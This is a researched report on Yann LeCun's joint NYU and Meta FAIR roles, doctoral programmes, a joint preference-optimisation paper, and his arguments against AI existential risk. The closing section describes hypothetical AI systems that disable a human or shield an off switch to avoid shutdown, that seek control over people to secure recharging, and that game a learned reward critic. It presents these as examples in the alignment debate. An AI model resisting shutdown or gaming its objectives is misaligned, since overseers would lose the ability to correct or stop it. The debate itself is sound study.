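# Yann LeCun, the NYU Center for Data Science and Meta's FAIR lab: the joint role and the research ties

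## What the appointment records show: LeCun at NYU and Facebook, 2003 to 2026

Yann LeCun is a French-born computer scientist best known for the convolutional network, a type of neural network widely used to recognise images and speech. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. From December 2013 to the end of 2025 he held both a research post at Facebook (later renamed Meta) in New York and a part-time professorship at New York University (NYU), where he had been the first director of the Center for Data Science (CDS), a teaching and research centre. At Facebook he founded the long-term AI research lab FAIR, whose name first stood for Facebook AI Research and now stands for Fundamental AI Research.

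LeCun's double post interests people who follow AI safety because he is a prominent critic of the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Some of his colleagues at CDS worked on alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Whether the company job affected the university's work depends first on what the job was, when it ran and what each side agreed to.

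### NYU before Facebook

LeCun joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988 and became head of image processing research at AT&T Labs in 1996, according to Dartmouth's short biography, *Yann LeCun*. He moved from industry to NYU as a professor in 2003. The computer scientist Rob Fergus arrived in 2008, and a year later he and LeCun founded the CILVR lab (Computational Intelligence, Learning, Vision, and Robotics). According to CILVR at NYU, the lab consists of faculty, research scientists, postdocs and students, and language is now its largest area of application. Its members come from CDS and other departments, so the lab overlaps with the centre but is separate from it.

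CDS came later and began mainly as a place to train people. Ball, who wrote the centre's notice of LeCun's appointment as its first director, described the centre's purpose as teaching students to draw useful knowledge from very large amounts of data. The centre planned a two-year master's degree taught by staff from across the university, with applications opening in February 2013. It was based at the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, where NYU does its mathematics and much of its computer science.

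The biographies give different start dates for LeCun's directorship of CDS. Dartmouth's gives 2011 to 2014, and Meta's company profile, *Yann LeCun*, gives 2012 to 2014. The difference may only reflect whether the planning period is counted. By either account, LeCun ran CDS for about a year after the degree opened for applications. The centre's later development, including its alignment research, took place under other directors.

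### The hiring in December 2013

LeCun gave the fullest account of the hiring in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science shortly afterwards. Facebook first called LeCun and Bengio for advice on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. When the company asked LeCun to join, he declined and suggested other people, because he had work in computational neuroscience and robotics that he could not do in industry and he did not want to leave New York. Mark Zuckerberg then told him by phone that he wanted to create a research lab, and LeCun repeated that he would not leave NYU or the city. Facebook accepted both conditions after LeCun visited California and spoke with Zuckerberg again.

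LeCun said he would stay at CDS and Courant part-time, go on teaching, and keep his lab with its students and postdocs. He would give up the directorship of CDS, where Raghu Varadhan had become interim director. Facebook's New York researchers would work at 770 Broadway, up the street from his NYU office. LeCun also said he would "probably" steer his university lab towards principles and away from applications. That remark is the most direct evidence in the hiring record that the Facebook job might change the content of research at NYU.

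LeCun announced the news on December 9, 2013, in a post reproduced in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013). He confirmed that he would remain a part-time professor and continue his research and teaching. *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (AFP, 2013) reported that the lab would have teams in New York, London and Menlo Park, California, and that LeCun would start in January. Facebook hired Fergus from NYU at the same time, as The Conversation noted, so both founders of CILVR joined the company.

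Facebook and CDS also had some kind of institutional agreement. According to MediaPost's *Facebook Taps NYU's LeCun To Lead AI Lab* (2013), LeCun wrote that the two had entered a partnership to carry out research in data science, machine learning and AI. His post presented the laboratory as Facebook's own creation, with himself as its director, so AFP overstated the agreement when it described a partnership with NYU for a new centre for artificial intelligence. A shared lab would also have needed a governance arrangement, and nobody described one. The announcements gave no sum of money, duration or joint projects, and neither party appears to have published a contract since.

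In the NYU Center for Data Science interview, LeCun explained the partnership largely by proximity. He could do academic-style research at Courant and lead projects at Facebook that suited an industrial setting better. He thought the partnership had helped NYU's reputation, because students, faculty and postdocs who had hesitated about the university were now taking an interest. Facebook's gain, access to recruits, was clearer. Asked why the company wanted a New York lab, LeCun cited the talent around the city and named CDS first among the institutions there. He added that Facebook could recruit people with experience of industrial research, as well as Europeans who would move to New York but not to California. A university that supplies a company with talent does not necessarily get an equal return. LeCun was also speaking to his own centre's writer about a job he had just accepted, so his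 account is good evidence of the partnership's terms but weaker evidence of its benefits.

### How the two jobs fitted together

For years, *Yann LeCun's Home Page* listed an NYU office at 60 Fifth Avenue and a Facebook office at 770 Broadway, each with its own email address and assistant. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* reported in 2018 that LeCun spent 80% of his time at Facebook, which would leave one day of a five-day week for NYU.

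Facebook used the term "dual affiliation" for professors who held a university post and a company research job at once. LeCun's early agreement with Zuckerberg had become a model for hiring other researchers. By Axios' count, Facebook had hired at least a dozen AI researchers into dual roles, and some academics objected strongly. GeekWire reported that the company had recently extended the programme to the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford.

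LeCun's position at Facebook changed at about the same time. In January 2018 Quartz reported that he was stepping down as head of FAIR to become chief AI scientist, and that Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, would succeed him. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?* corrected part of this, reporting that Pesenti was taking a new post as vice president of AI, above FAIR and the applied machine learning group, and that FAIR's management had changed several months earlier. The earlier date fits Dartmouth's biography, which ends LeCun's FAIR directorship in 2017. As chief AI scientist, he concentrated on scientific direction, AI strategy and what the magazine called external "evangelism".

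The dates make the phrase "joint role" look misleading. LeCun's directorship of CDS was ending as his directorship of FAIR began, and from 2018 until the spring of 2025 he was the standing director of neither. For most of the twelve years, the formal tie was one senior scientist who held a professorship at NYU and a strategic post at Facebook (later Meta). He certainly had influence in both places, but his titles alone are no reason to think he assigned other people's research at CDS.

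LeCun remained active at NYU while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. The university named him the first holder of its Jacob T. Schwartz chair in October 2023. In May 2024, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and NYU's president, Linda Mills, announced a Global AI Frontier Lab, a venture between the university and the South Korean government. They named LeCun and Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at Courant and CDS, as its heads. CILVR at NYU reported both the chair and the lab in its news.

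### The end of the Meta job

FAIR had been losing influence within Meta for some years before LeCun left. Goldman (2025), in *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*, traced the decline through several reorganisations. In 2022 Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs, its division for virtual and augmented reality, and many researchers left. The lab regained some influence in 2023 when it built Llama, a large language model (a neural network that learns to predict text). Llama was the first freely available model to rival those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In January 2024 Meta combined FAIR with its generative AI product team, which took over later versions of Llama.

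Many of the seven former employees who spoke to Goldman described a lab in which products had displaced open-ended research. They also said that FAIR got less computing power than the product teams, which Meta would neither confirm nor deny. LeCun disputed this account and called the change "a new beginning" in which FAIR could return to long-term work. The former staff may have had grievances, and LeCun had reason to defend his lab, but the documented transfer of Llama to another team supports the former staff's main claim.

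In spring 2025, Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, announced her resignation, and LeCun led the lab temporarily while Meta looked for a successor. Meta chose Fergus, who had co-founded LeCun's NYU lab and, like LeCun, had helped start FAIR. Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab* reported that he was returning after five years at Google DeepMind. Meta then created a "Superintelligence Lab" and appointed Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, as chief AI officer. Job cuts that year also affected FAIR.

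The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* linked these moves to LeCun's exit. The new structure had pushed him away from the centre of Meta's strategy, and he had reportedly struggled to fund fundamental research. The company had also tightened its control over publications, which FAIR researchers saw as a limit on academic freedom. Much of this comes from unnamed insiders. If the report on publications is right, it matters especially for the NYU tie, because a professor who shares projects and students with a company needs to be able to publish the results.

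On November 11, 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave Meta. He confirmed it on November 18 and said he would stay until the end of the year. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, aims to build world models, learned models that predict how a situation will change after a given action. In December, Smith (2025) reported in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* that the company would have its headquarters in Paris, with LeCun as executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health technology company Nabla, as chief executive. The company was then seeking €500 million.

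LeCun presented the company as a continuation of research he had been doing "with colleagues at FAIR, at NYU, and beyond". He said Meta would be a partner, and Smith added that Meta would not invest. As in 2013, the public learned very little about the terms of the partnership.

LeCun kept his NYU professorship after leaving Meta, and he still combines it with a company post. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Yann LeCun* lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs and as holder of NYU's Schwartz chair, which spans data science, neural science, computer science and electrical engineering.

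### FAIR and CDS at the end of 2026

Fergus was probably still running FAIR in December 2026, though the evidence is thin. A 2026 profile of the lab by AI Engineer describes him as leading its longer-term research within Meta's reorganised AI operation, and there appears to be no later report of a successor. The Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, who joined Meta as a vice president of AI research in June 2026, could easily be mistaken for one. Chow (2026) called Song research chief in *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*. A Chinese-language report by 机器之心, *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, says Song works in Meta Superintelligence Labs and reports to Nat Friedman. Neither report puts Song in charge of FAIR.

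It is harder to tell whether FAIR still has a New York group. Manhattan was one of its first three sites, but there seems to be no recent public account of a team there. Company profiles are unreliable evidence because Meta's page on LeCun still described him as its chief AI scientist in New York after he had left.

In 2025 NYU leased 1.1 million square feet at 770 Broadway for 70 years and paid $935 million upfront, according to The Real Deal's *NYU Finalizes Massive Lease at Vornado's 770 Broadway* (2025). The university also took over the existing office leases and the income from them. The Real Deal put Meta's remaining space at 500,000 square feet, a figure that seems to date from 2024, and by its account NYU became Meta's landlord. But Connect CRE's *NYU Will Master Lease Vornado's 770 Broadway* had reported earlier that NYU's lease would start after Meta's expired in 2025. The two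 accounts are hard to reconcile, and Meta may have left the building. NYU plans to turn the vacant floors into laboratories, classrooms and workstations.

On November 13, 2025, NYU announced the Courant Institute School of Mathematics, Computing, and Data Science, which brings together the mathematics department, an expanded computer science department and CDS. Under the plan, CDS becomes a department that can grant tenure, according to the Courant Institute (2025). The new school's first dean is Gérard Ben Arous, who led the university-wide data science initiative that CDS was part of when it was founded.

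### Money, inventions and hours

The public record documents LeCun's titles well but contains little that would measure the tie between NYU and Facebook. It gives no figure for his pay from either employer. It also does not establish whether Facebook gave CDS money, supported students or lent computing power under the 2013 partnership. Any such support could have made the centre somewhat dependent on the company, but the partnership may have amounted to little more than a statement of goodwill in an announcement.

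Neither NYU nor Facebook seems to have published its rules on intellectual property, either. LeCun supervised NYU students while he worked for Facebook, which had its own interest in their field, so someone must have decided who owned the code, data and inventions when a project drew on both institutions. Those rules would show whether Facebook could delay a student's paper or claim a patent on the work.

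The 80% figure for LeCun's hours covers only one of the twelve years, and Axios did not explain where it came from. It may reflect a contract or LeCun's own estimate. It also cannot account for time that counted for both employers, such as an afternoon with a doctoral student on a problem that FAIR was also working on. LeCun's current division of time between AMI Labs and NYU is not public.

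## What people and joint papers show about the exchange between NYU and FAIR

No contract has been published, so the best evidence of what NYU and FAIR exchanged is the careers of the people who worked at both and the papers they wrote together. A few professors held posts at both, doctoral students worked at FAIR as interns or visiting researchers, and Meta hired some graduates.

### Professors with two posts

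LeCun and Fergus are the clearest cases. The NYU Center for Data Science's *PhD Students* lists LeCun as an adviser to two of nearly 60 doctoral students, Yilun Kuang and Ying Wang, and Fergus as an adviser to one, Anthony Guanxun Chen. Cho advises ten. The list is undated, but it includes a student who arrived in 2025, the year Fergus returned to Meta to run FAIR. The centre therefore probably still has a student whose adviser works at FAIR, even though LeCun has left Meta. LeCun and Fergus may also supervise students in Courant's computer science department, whom this list would not cover.

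Julia Kempe, who also advises CDS students, apparently supervised students from other universities inside Meta, which suggests that she had a role at FAIR too. Her group page at NYU describes three former members as "hosted at Meta FAIR": Skander Moalla of EPFL in Switzerland, Shobhita Sundaram of MIT and Natasha Butt of the University of Amsterdam.

Kempe now seems to have a similar arrangement with LeCun's new company, AMI Labs. Two doctoral students who joined her group in 2026 divide their time between AMI Labs and a French institution, one at the École normale supérieure (ENS) and the other at the computing institute INRIA. These students are the most direct documented student tie between an NYU research group and AMI Labs, and again neither is enrolled at NYU. Ying Wang's case is less clear. According to the Agentic Learning AI Lab, Wang works on world models, the main subject of AMI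 Labs, and the company's executive chairman co-advises Wang. There is no public sign that Wang works for the company.

The professors' own pages give little evidence of money from Facebook. Cho's long list of thanks includes Facebook AI Research once, for 2016, without a sum, while Google, Samsung and NVIDIA each appear several times. Joan Bruna, another NYU professor who advises CDS students, names Google and Samsung among the sponsors on a group page at NYU, but not Facebook or Meta. These lists cover grants to individual professors, so a payment to a department would not appear in them. GeekWire reported in 2018 that Facebook was giving millions to the universities in its dual-affiliation programme, but did not give a figure for each university.

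### Doctoral students at FAIR

The student route had more formal terms. Meta began a series of joint programmes for doctoral students in 2020, with NYU among the first partners, according to the University of Washington's *New Meta AI Mentorship Program enables Allen School Ph.D. students to collaborate* (2022). Interns usually leave their university for a summer to work on a company's project. Facebook AI (2021) contrasted its programme at Carnegie Mellon with an internship, saying students would do their research with both their thesis adviser and a Facebook researcher.

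Washington's terms are the most detailed. Students spent eight paid hours a week at Meta's Seattle office during the academic year and 40 hours a week in the summer, for one year with an option on a second. Meta's sponsorship covered tuition and a stipend. The programme encouraged students to publish the results and use them in their dissertations. NYU's terms may have differed in detail, but Meta's job posting for autumn 2025, *Visiting Researcher, AI Mentorship Program (PhD)*, describes the same basic arrangement. It invited doctoral students at Courant and CDS, and at Washington, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, to apply for one to two years of work at a nearby Meta office, part-time in term and full-time in summer.

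Three details of the postings bear on academic independence. The job's listed responsibilities included producing publications, at a time when FAIR's own researchers were reportedly facing tighter control over what they published. The qualifying research fields included "Safety & Alignment", so the programme did not formally exclude students who worked on alignment. A version for NYU applicants, Meta's *Visiting Researcher, AI Mentorship Program*, required the student's main adviser to be tenured or on the tenure track, and allowed exceptions only "where no potential conflict exists". That requirement concerns the adviser's university rank, so on its face it would not exclude a student whose adviser also worked for Meta.

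Jingtong Su, a CDS student of Kempe's interested in robustness, safety and interpretability, spent two years as a visiting researcher at FAIR, mentored by Karen Ullrich. The best-documented student visit is that of Richard Yuanzhe Pang, who earned a computer science doctorate at Courant under He He and Cho, in a language group within CILVR. By Pang's account, the visit to FAIR ran on and off from October 2022 to July 2024, with the Meta researcher Jason Weston as mentor. Weston also sat on Pang's five-member dissertation committee, so a Meta researcher helped judge an NYU degree based partly on work done at Meta.

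### Where the graduates went

Pang joined Meta after graduating and by September 2024 was a research scientist on the Llama team in New York, working on the training that follows a language model's pretraining. Joining Meta was unusual among the people on the group pages. Kempe lists four CDS doctoral graduates who left between 2024 and 2026. Su, who had spent two years at FAIR, went to Reflection AI, and the others went to ByteDance, Morgan Stanley and a research institute in Chicago. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, a former CDS faculty fellow in the group, went to FAIR. Of the 25 alumni on Bruna's page, two went to Meta, while others went to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, a hedge fund and several universities.

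Meta was one of many recruiters for these two groups. But professors decide whom to list and how, and neither group is a random sample of NYU's students. Calculating the share of NYU graduates hired by Meta would require records of every graduate, including those from LeCun's and Fergus's own groups, where more people probably went to Meta.

### A joint paper: training a model on its own reasoning

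Pang's time at FAIR led to a joint paper by the two institutions, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). The team wanted to make a language model better at problems that need several steps of reasoning. They built on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses so that the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Earlier work had used repeated rounds of DPO to improve general instruction-following, but this had done little for reasoning.

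They started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's own model, and a set of questions with known answers. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model, $M_t$, writes many responses to each question $x$, each made up of a chain of reasoning $c$ and a final answer $y$. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it wrote 30.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Nobody checks the reasoning itself.
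3. The program pairs correct responses (winners, $w$) with incorrect ones (losers, $l$), ten pairs per question on GSM8K.
4. Training on the pairs turns $M_t$ into $M_{t+1}$, which writes the responses for the next round.

In the fourth step, the model being trained, $M_\theta$, starts as a copy of $M_t$ and minimises this loss for each pair:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{M_\theta(c^w,y^w|x)}{M_t(c^w,y^w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{M_\theta(c^l,y^l|x)}{M_t(c^l,y^l|x)}\right) - \alpha\,\frac{\log M_\theta(c^w,y^w|x)}{|c^w|+|y^w|}
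$$

The first term is the standard DPO loss. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from $M_t$. The term shrinks as the winner gains probability relative to the loser. It depends only on the gap between them, so training can reduce it even while the winner becomes less likely, if the loser's probability falls faster. The second term, which Pang and colleagues added, prevents this by penalising the model when the winner has low probability. Dividing by the response's length stops long responses from dominating, and $\alpha$ sets the second term's weight.

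With the added term, one round of training reached 73.1% accuracy on GSM8K, against 61.8% for DPO alone on the same pairs. The winners' probability fell during training with DPO alone, as expected from the argument above. A second round with both terms raised accuracy to 78.0%. More data explains only part of that gain, since doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave 74.8%. Later rounds helped less, and the fourth added only half a percentage point.

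| Benchmark | Llama 2 before training | Fine-tuning on winners only | DPO alone | Full method, last round | Full method, majority vote of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6% | 65.2% | 61.8% | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 77.8% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.5% | 16.8% | 12.4% | 20.8% | 29.1% |

These scores are now of historical interest. GPT-4 had already reached 92.0% on GSM8K, and the method worked only on questions with a known correct answer. The ARC questions are multiple choice, so some of the reasoning labeled "winning" must have been wrong and reached the right letter by luck. Repeated preference training stayed in use. *LegalDrill* (2026) applies it to legal reasoning in small models and cites this paper among its predecessors.

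Of the six authors, Pang, Weizhe Yuan and Weston listed both FAIR and NYU as affiliations, Cho and He listed only NYU, and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar listed only FAIR. LeCun was not an author. The affiliations show that the two institutions collaborated, but not who chose the problem or who could have stopped the paper. The authors did not say who owned the 64 A100 chips they trained on, though Meta seems the more likely owner. Pang lists Llama 3 as a notable later use of the method, so Meta probably benefited directly from work that two NYU professors helped produce. NYU got a publication at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and material for a doctoral thesis.

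Much of the same team wrote *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which the model also judges its own responses, and a paper on improving chatbots with the feedback implicit in users' replies. Other joint work had less to do with Meta's products. FAIR and NYU's medical school began fastMRI in 2018 to shorten MRI scans by reconstructing images from fewer measurements. SuperGLUE, a widely used 2019 set of language-understanding tests, had authors from NYU, FAIR, the University of Washington and DeepMind. These examples show that the exchange went well beyond LeCun's own projects, though a handful of well-known papers cannot establish how much of NYU's research involved FAIR.

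### The dispute over dual affiliation

Academics disagreed about whether such arrangements were good for universities. In 2018 the Berkeley professor Ben Recht and two other computer scientists attacked dual affiliation in a blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". According to Axios, they argued that it harmed students and held back research and innovation. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, worried about accountability, because a company's researchers answer to the company. He proposed that professors split their time equally between the two employers instead of giving the company 80%. The critics Axios interviewed preferred that companies fund chairs, fellowships and grants instead.

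LeCun defended the model to reporters in the same year, mainly against the charge of "brain drain". He said that Facebook took only one or two people from each university, let those people keep meaningful research opportunities, and was "not too possessive about IP" (intellectual property). Facebook also planned to support doctoral students who worked with FAIR and their professors. In Fortune's account of a July 2018 briefing, he also said that law and medicine had long had similar arrangements, and that it "would be stupid if by establishing ourselves there, we kill the pipeline", since Facebook needed universities to keep training its future employees.

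Self-interest gives a company that wants recruits a reason to keep doctoral programmes alive, but much less reason to care whether students work on questions that are useless or awkward for the company. The limit on hiring is also weaker than it seems, because NYU was still within it when Facebook hired two of its professors in 2013, even though those two were the founders of the same lab.

Some institutions refused joint appointments. In *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (Matthews, 2018), Martin Stratmann, president of Germany's Max Planck Society, said the society did not allow them because it wanted to set its own rules and ethics. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, admitted to Matthews that a dean would not usually criticise a company in public over a passing frustration, because it was often part of a larger relationship. A professor who also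 draws a salary from the company has at least as much reason to keep quiet. However, Jitendra Malik, who had joined FAIR while still advising students at Berkeley, told Axios that researchers there chose their own topics and could publish results that reflected badly on Facebook.

### What the studies of departing professors found

The study that comes closest to testing the dispute supports the critics, though it measures startup founding, which neither side had emphasized. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied whether students founded fewer AI startups after AI professors took industry jobs. They collected the professors' career histories by hand from LinkedIn and checked them against publication records, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). In *The AI brain drain*, Gofman (2021) counted 211 tenured or tenure-track professors who took full-time or part-time industry posts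 between 2004 and 2018. The outcome data covered 177 AI startups founded by 363 graduates of 69 North American universities.

Universities that lost professors produced fewer AI startups, and those startups raised less money. Doctoral students were the most affected. The published version, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024), reports significant effects for tenured professors, professors at top universities and deep-learning specialists. LeCun belongs to all three groups. Gofman and Jin judged that unobserved shocks to a city or university were unlikely to explain the results.

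Gofman's follow-up work compared professors who left completely with those who kept a university post. The part-time arrangement had worse results, which surprised Gofman. A professor with two jobs has less time for students and occupies a position that the university could otherwise fill. When universities replaced a departed professor with someone of similar standing, the researchers found no measurable effect on startups. This seriously weakens LeCun's defence, which treated keeping a professor part-time as clearly better for a university than losing one.

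Gofman acknowledged another explanation. The most prominent professors are the most likely to keep a university post, so their partial absence might do more damage simply because they had more to teach. The part-time group was also small. Metz (2019) reported in *When the A.I. Professor Leaves, Students Suffer, Study Says* that an early draft of the study had 68 such professors, compared with 153 who left altogether. Some in the final sample had founded their own companies, which differs from holding a research post at FAIR. Startups are also a narrow measure of what students learn, and would not capture Pang's career, which included a FAIR mentor and several publications.

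Newer studies are much larger but less informative about dual posts. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. They compared academics who moved to industry with similar academics who moved between universities, from three years before the move to three years after. Those who went to industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year and obtained about 530% more patents, and they earned 63% more than the comparison group. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists, also found that those who joined top technology firms published less afterwards, and put the loss at roughly 1,000 public AI papers a year.

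If moving completely to industry reduces publishing that much, a professor who keeps a university post might publish more than one who leaves, which would support LeCun's side. Neither result tests this directly. Akcigit and colleagues classify researchers by their highest-paying job, so a professor who earned most of his income at Facebook would count as working in industry. They did find that the share of academics' income from second jobs had been growing since about 2017, and their data understate that share because they omit most consulting fees. No study appears to compare Etzioni's equal split with an 80–20 one.

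By 2026 the competition for researchers had gone beyond what the 2018 argument covered. Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, cited a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reported that professors of economics and mathematics had taken leave from their universities to join Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, told Tiku that the prospect of such jobs could narrow the research agendas even of people who hadn't taken one. If Casper is right, a student at CDS could feel that pressure without working at FAIR. Given where NYU's graduates have gone, much of it would come from companies other than Meta.

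## What LeCun's public statements show: the case against existential risk and the replies

Since at least 2019, LeCun has argued in essays, talks and interviews against existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Until he left Meta, he usually did so as both an NYU professor and a company scientist. Critics have attributed his views to his job at Meta, but this section covers his arguments first because a sound argument gives little reason to look for a motive. He makes four arguments: machines will not want to dominate people, engineers can build safe goals into them, large language models (LLMs) lack abilities that a dangerous system would need, and progress will be gradual enough for engineers to fix problems as they appear.

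### Would an intelligent machine want power?

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, evolution gave animals a survival instinct, which led to the impulse to dominate others, and AI has neither because it never had to evolve. In the online discussion that followed, LeCun added that orangutans, which are not social, show no domineering behaviour.

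Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, took part in the same discussion, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a robot whose only reward, worth 1, comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby will switch the robot off with probability $p$ unless it presses a button that disables the person. The robot's expected reward is $1-p$ if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better for any $p$ above zero. The robot needs no survival instinct to do this, because staying switched on is useful for fetching coffee, as it is for almost any other goal. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence.

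LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine but foolish enough to give it an objective without safeguards. He compared the concern to worrying about cars without brakes. A safeguard does work in Russell's example. If the designers subtract a penalty $h$ for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth $1-h$, and the robot leaves the person alone whenever $h$ exceeds $p$.

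But the penalty covers only the harm the designers thought of. Zador, defending LeCun's side, suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch instead of killing anyone. That plan would escape the penalty and still leave nobody able to stop the robot, an outcome Russell said he wanted to avoid.

LeCun also said designers could add new terms to an objective when problems appeared. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that the example proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were partly right, since Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it. However, its ranking software had no means of resisting the correction.

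LeCun also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, and that a second machine built only to neutralise it would win if it had similar computing power. Yoshua Bengio, who was in effect moderating, thought Russell was worried that such defensive machines could be misaligned too. Bengio suggested that the real disagreement might be over how much risk to accept. In his view, LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, but Russell would not be.

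Russell is right on the narrower point that a machine can have a reason to seek control without an evolved desire for it. Whether engineers can write objectives with no dangerous gaps is still an open question, and LeCun has proposed a design meant to achieve this.

### How objective-driven AI would choose a plan

The design comes from LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper he signed with both his NYU and Meta affiliations. He later called the approach objective-driven AI. When the system plans, it works through these steps:

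1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow from those actions.
4. A cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats the prediction and scoring until it has a cheap plan.
6. The system carries out the first action, or the first few, then observes the world again and starts over.

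Control engineers know this as model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs mainly in that the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function from data. The cost has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and a trainable part, the critic, which estimates future intrinsic cost. In its summary of the design, Meta AI cited avoiding wasted energy as an example of an intrinsic cost.

LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT, divided the costs differently. A task cost measures how far the outcome is from the goal. Guardrail costs are permanent terms that penalise harmful states anywhere along the predicted path. In symbols, the system looks for the actions $a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}$ that minimise

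$$
J = C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k} G_k(\hat{s}_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(\hat{s}_t, a_t),
$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted state at step $t$, starting from the perceived state $\hat{s}_0$, and $G_k$ is the $k$-th guardrail cost. LeCun's slides promised that minimising the costs "gives guarantees". An LLM, by contrast, chooses its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with no explicit check on where the output leads.

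The hats on the states show that the system scores predictions, which can be wrong. For example, a hospital robot delivering medicine might have a task cost equal to the delivery time in minutes, with a guardrail that adds 100 for any state in which it hits a person. A patient is about to step through a door into the short corridor, but the world model predicts that the door will stay shut.

| Plan | Task cost | Predicted guardrail cost | Predicted total | Actual total |
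|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 2 | 0 | 2 | 102 |
| Long corridor | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait for a porter | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The robot takes the short corridor, which is the worst of the three plans. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million would not help, because the predicted path contains no collision to penalise.

LeCun's design has some protection against this. The robot commits only to its first few actions, so it may see the patient in time to change its plan. The world model can also produce several plausible futures, and LeCun's talk allowed for planning against either the average or the worst of them. Suppose the model gives the door a 2% chance of opening. The short corridor then has an average cost of $2 + 0.02 \times 100 = 4$, below the long route's 6, so the robot takes it. If the robot plans for the worst case, the short corridor's cost is 102 and it takes the long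 route.

Worst-case planning is safer here, but it works only if the model includes the open door among its plausible futures. It could also make a robot useless, since almost any action has some conceivable disastrous result. LeCun's slides listed planning with inaccurate world models, and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain, among the problems still to solve. For alignment in general, he proposed trial and error, with tests in "sand-boxed" systems, which are isolated from the outside world. He compared writing objectives for machines to making laws.

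### Problems with the costs themselves

Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to decide what the fixed costs should contain. Steven Byrnes's *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) is the most detailed reply to the design. Byrnes accepted that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solved a hard problem that LeCun's paper covered in a few sentences.

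LeCun had suggested hunger, pain and curiosity as possible intrinsic costs. Byrnes pointed out that each gives a machine a reason to seek control over people. For example, if a machine is penalized for low battery charge and humans might refuse to recharge it, it benefits from being able to recharge without their permission. LeCun had also suggested social drives, such as finding human joy pleasant. Byrnes imagined building one by asking people to rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, training a network to reproduce the ratings, and then freezing that network inside the machine. The network might give very high scores to people strapped to beds on a heroin drip who thank the machine for keeping the drip running.

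The mechanism behind that lurid example is familiar. A network trained on ordinary scenes gives unreliable scores to unusual ones, and a planner searches a very large set of possible actions for the best score. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is that the top plan scored well because of an error. Byrnes noted that the same thing can happen with the critic, which has to evaluate plans unlike any it has encountered. Bengio had made a similar point in 2019. When LeCun proposed using equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives, Bengio replied that learned critics tend to be biased and that training a system against a fixed critic does not work.

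The design in the 2022 paper also leaves two ways around a cost that nobody can change. First, another module, the configurator, sets the weight of each intrinsic cost for the task at hand, so a permanent guardrail could have very little effect unless its weight were permanent too. Second, the six steps above describe only one of the system's two modes. To save computation, the system can train a fast policy to imitate its planned actions, and that policy then acts without using the world model or the costs. Guardrails would shape the policy during training but would not check each action it takes.

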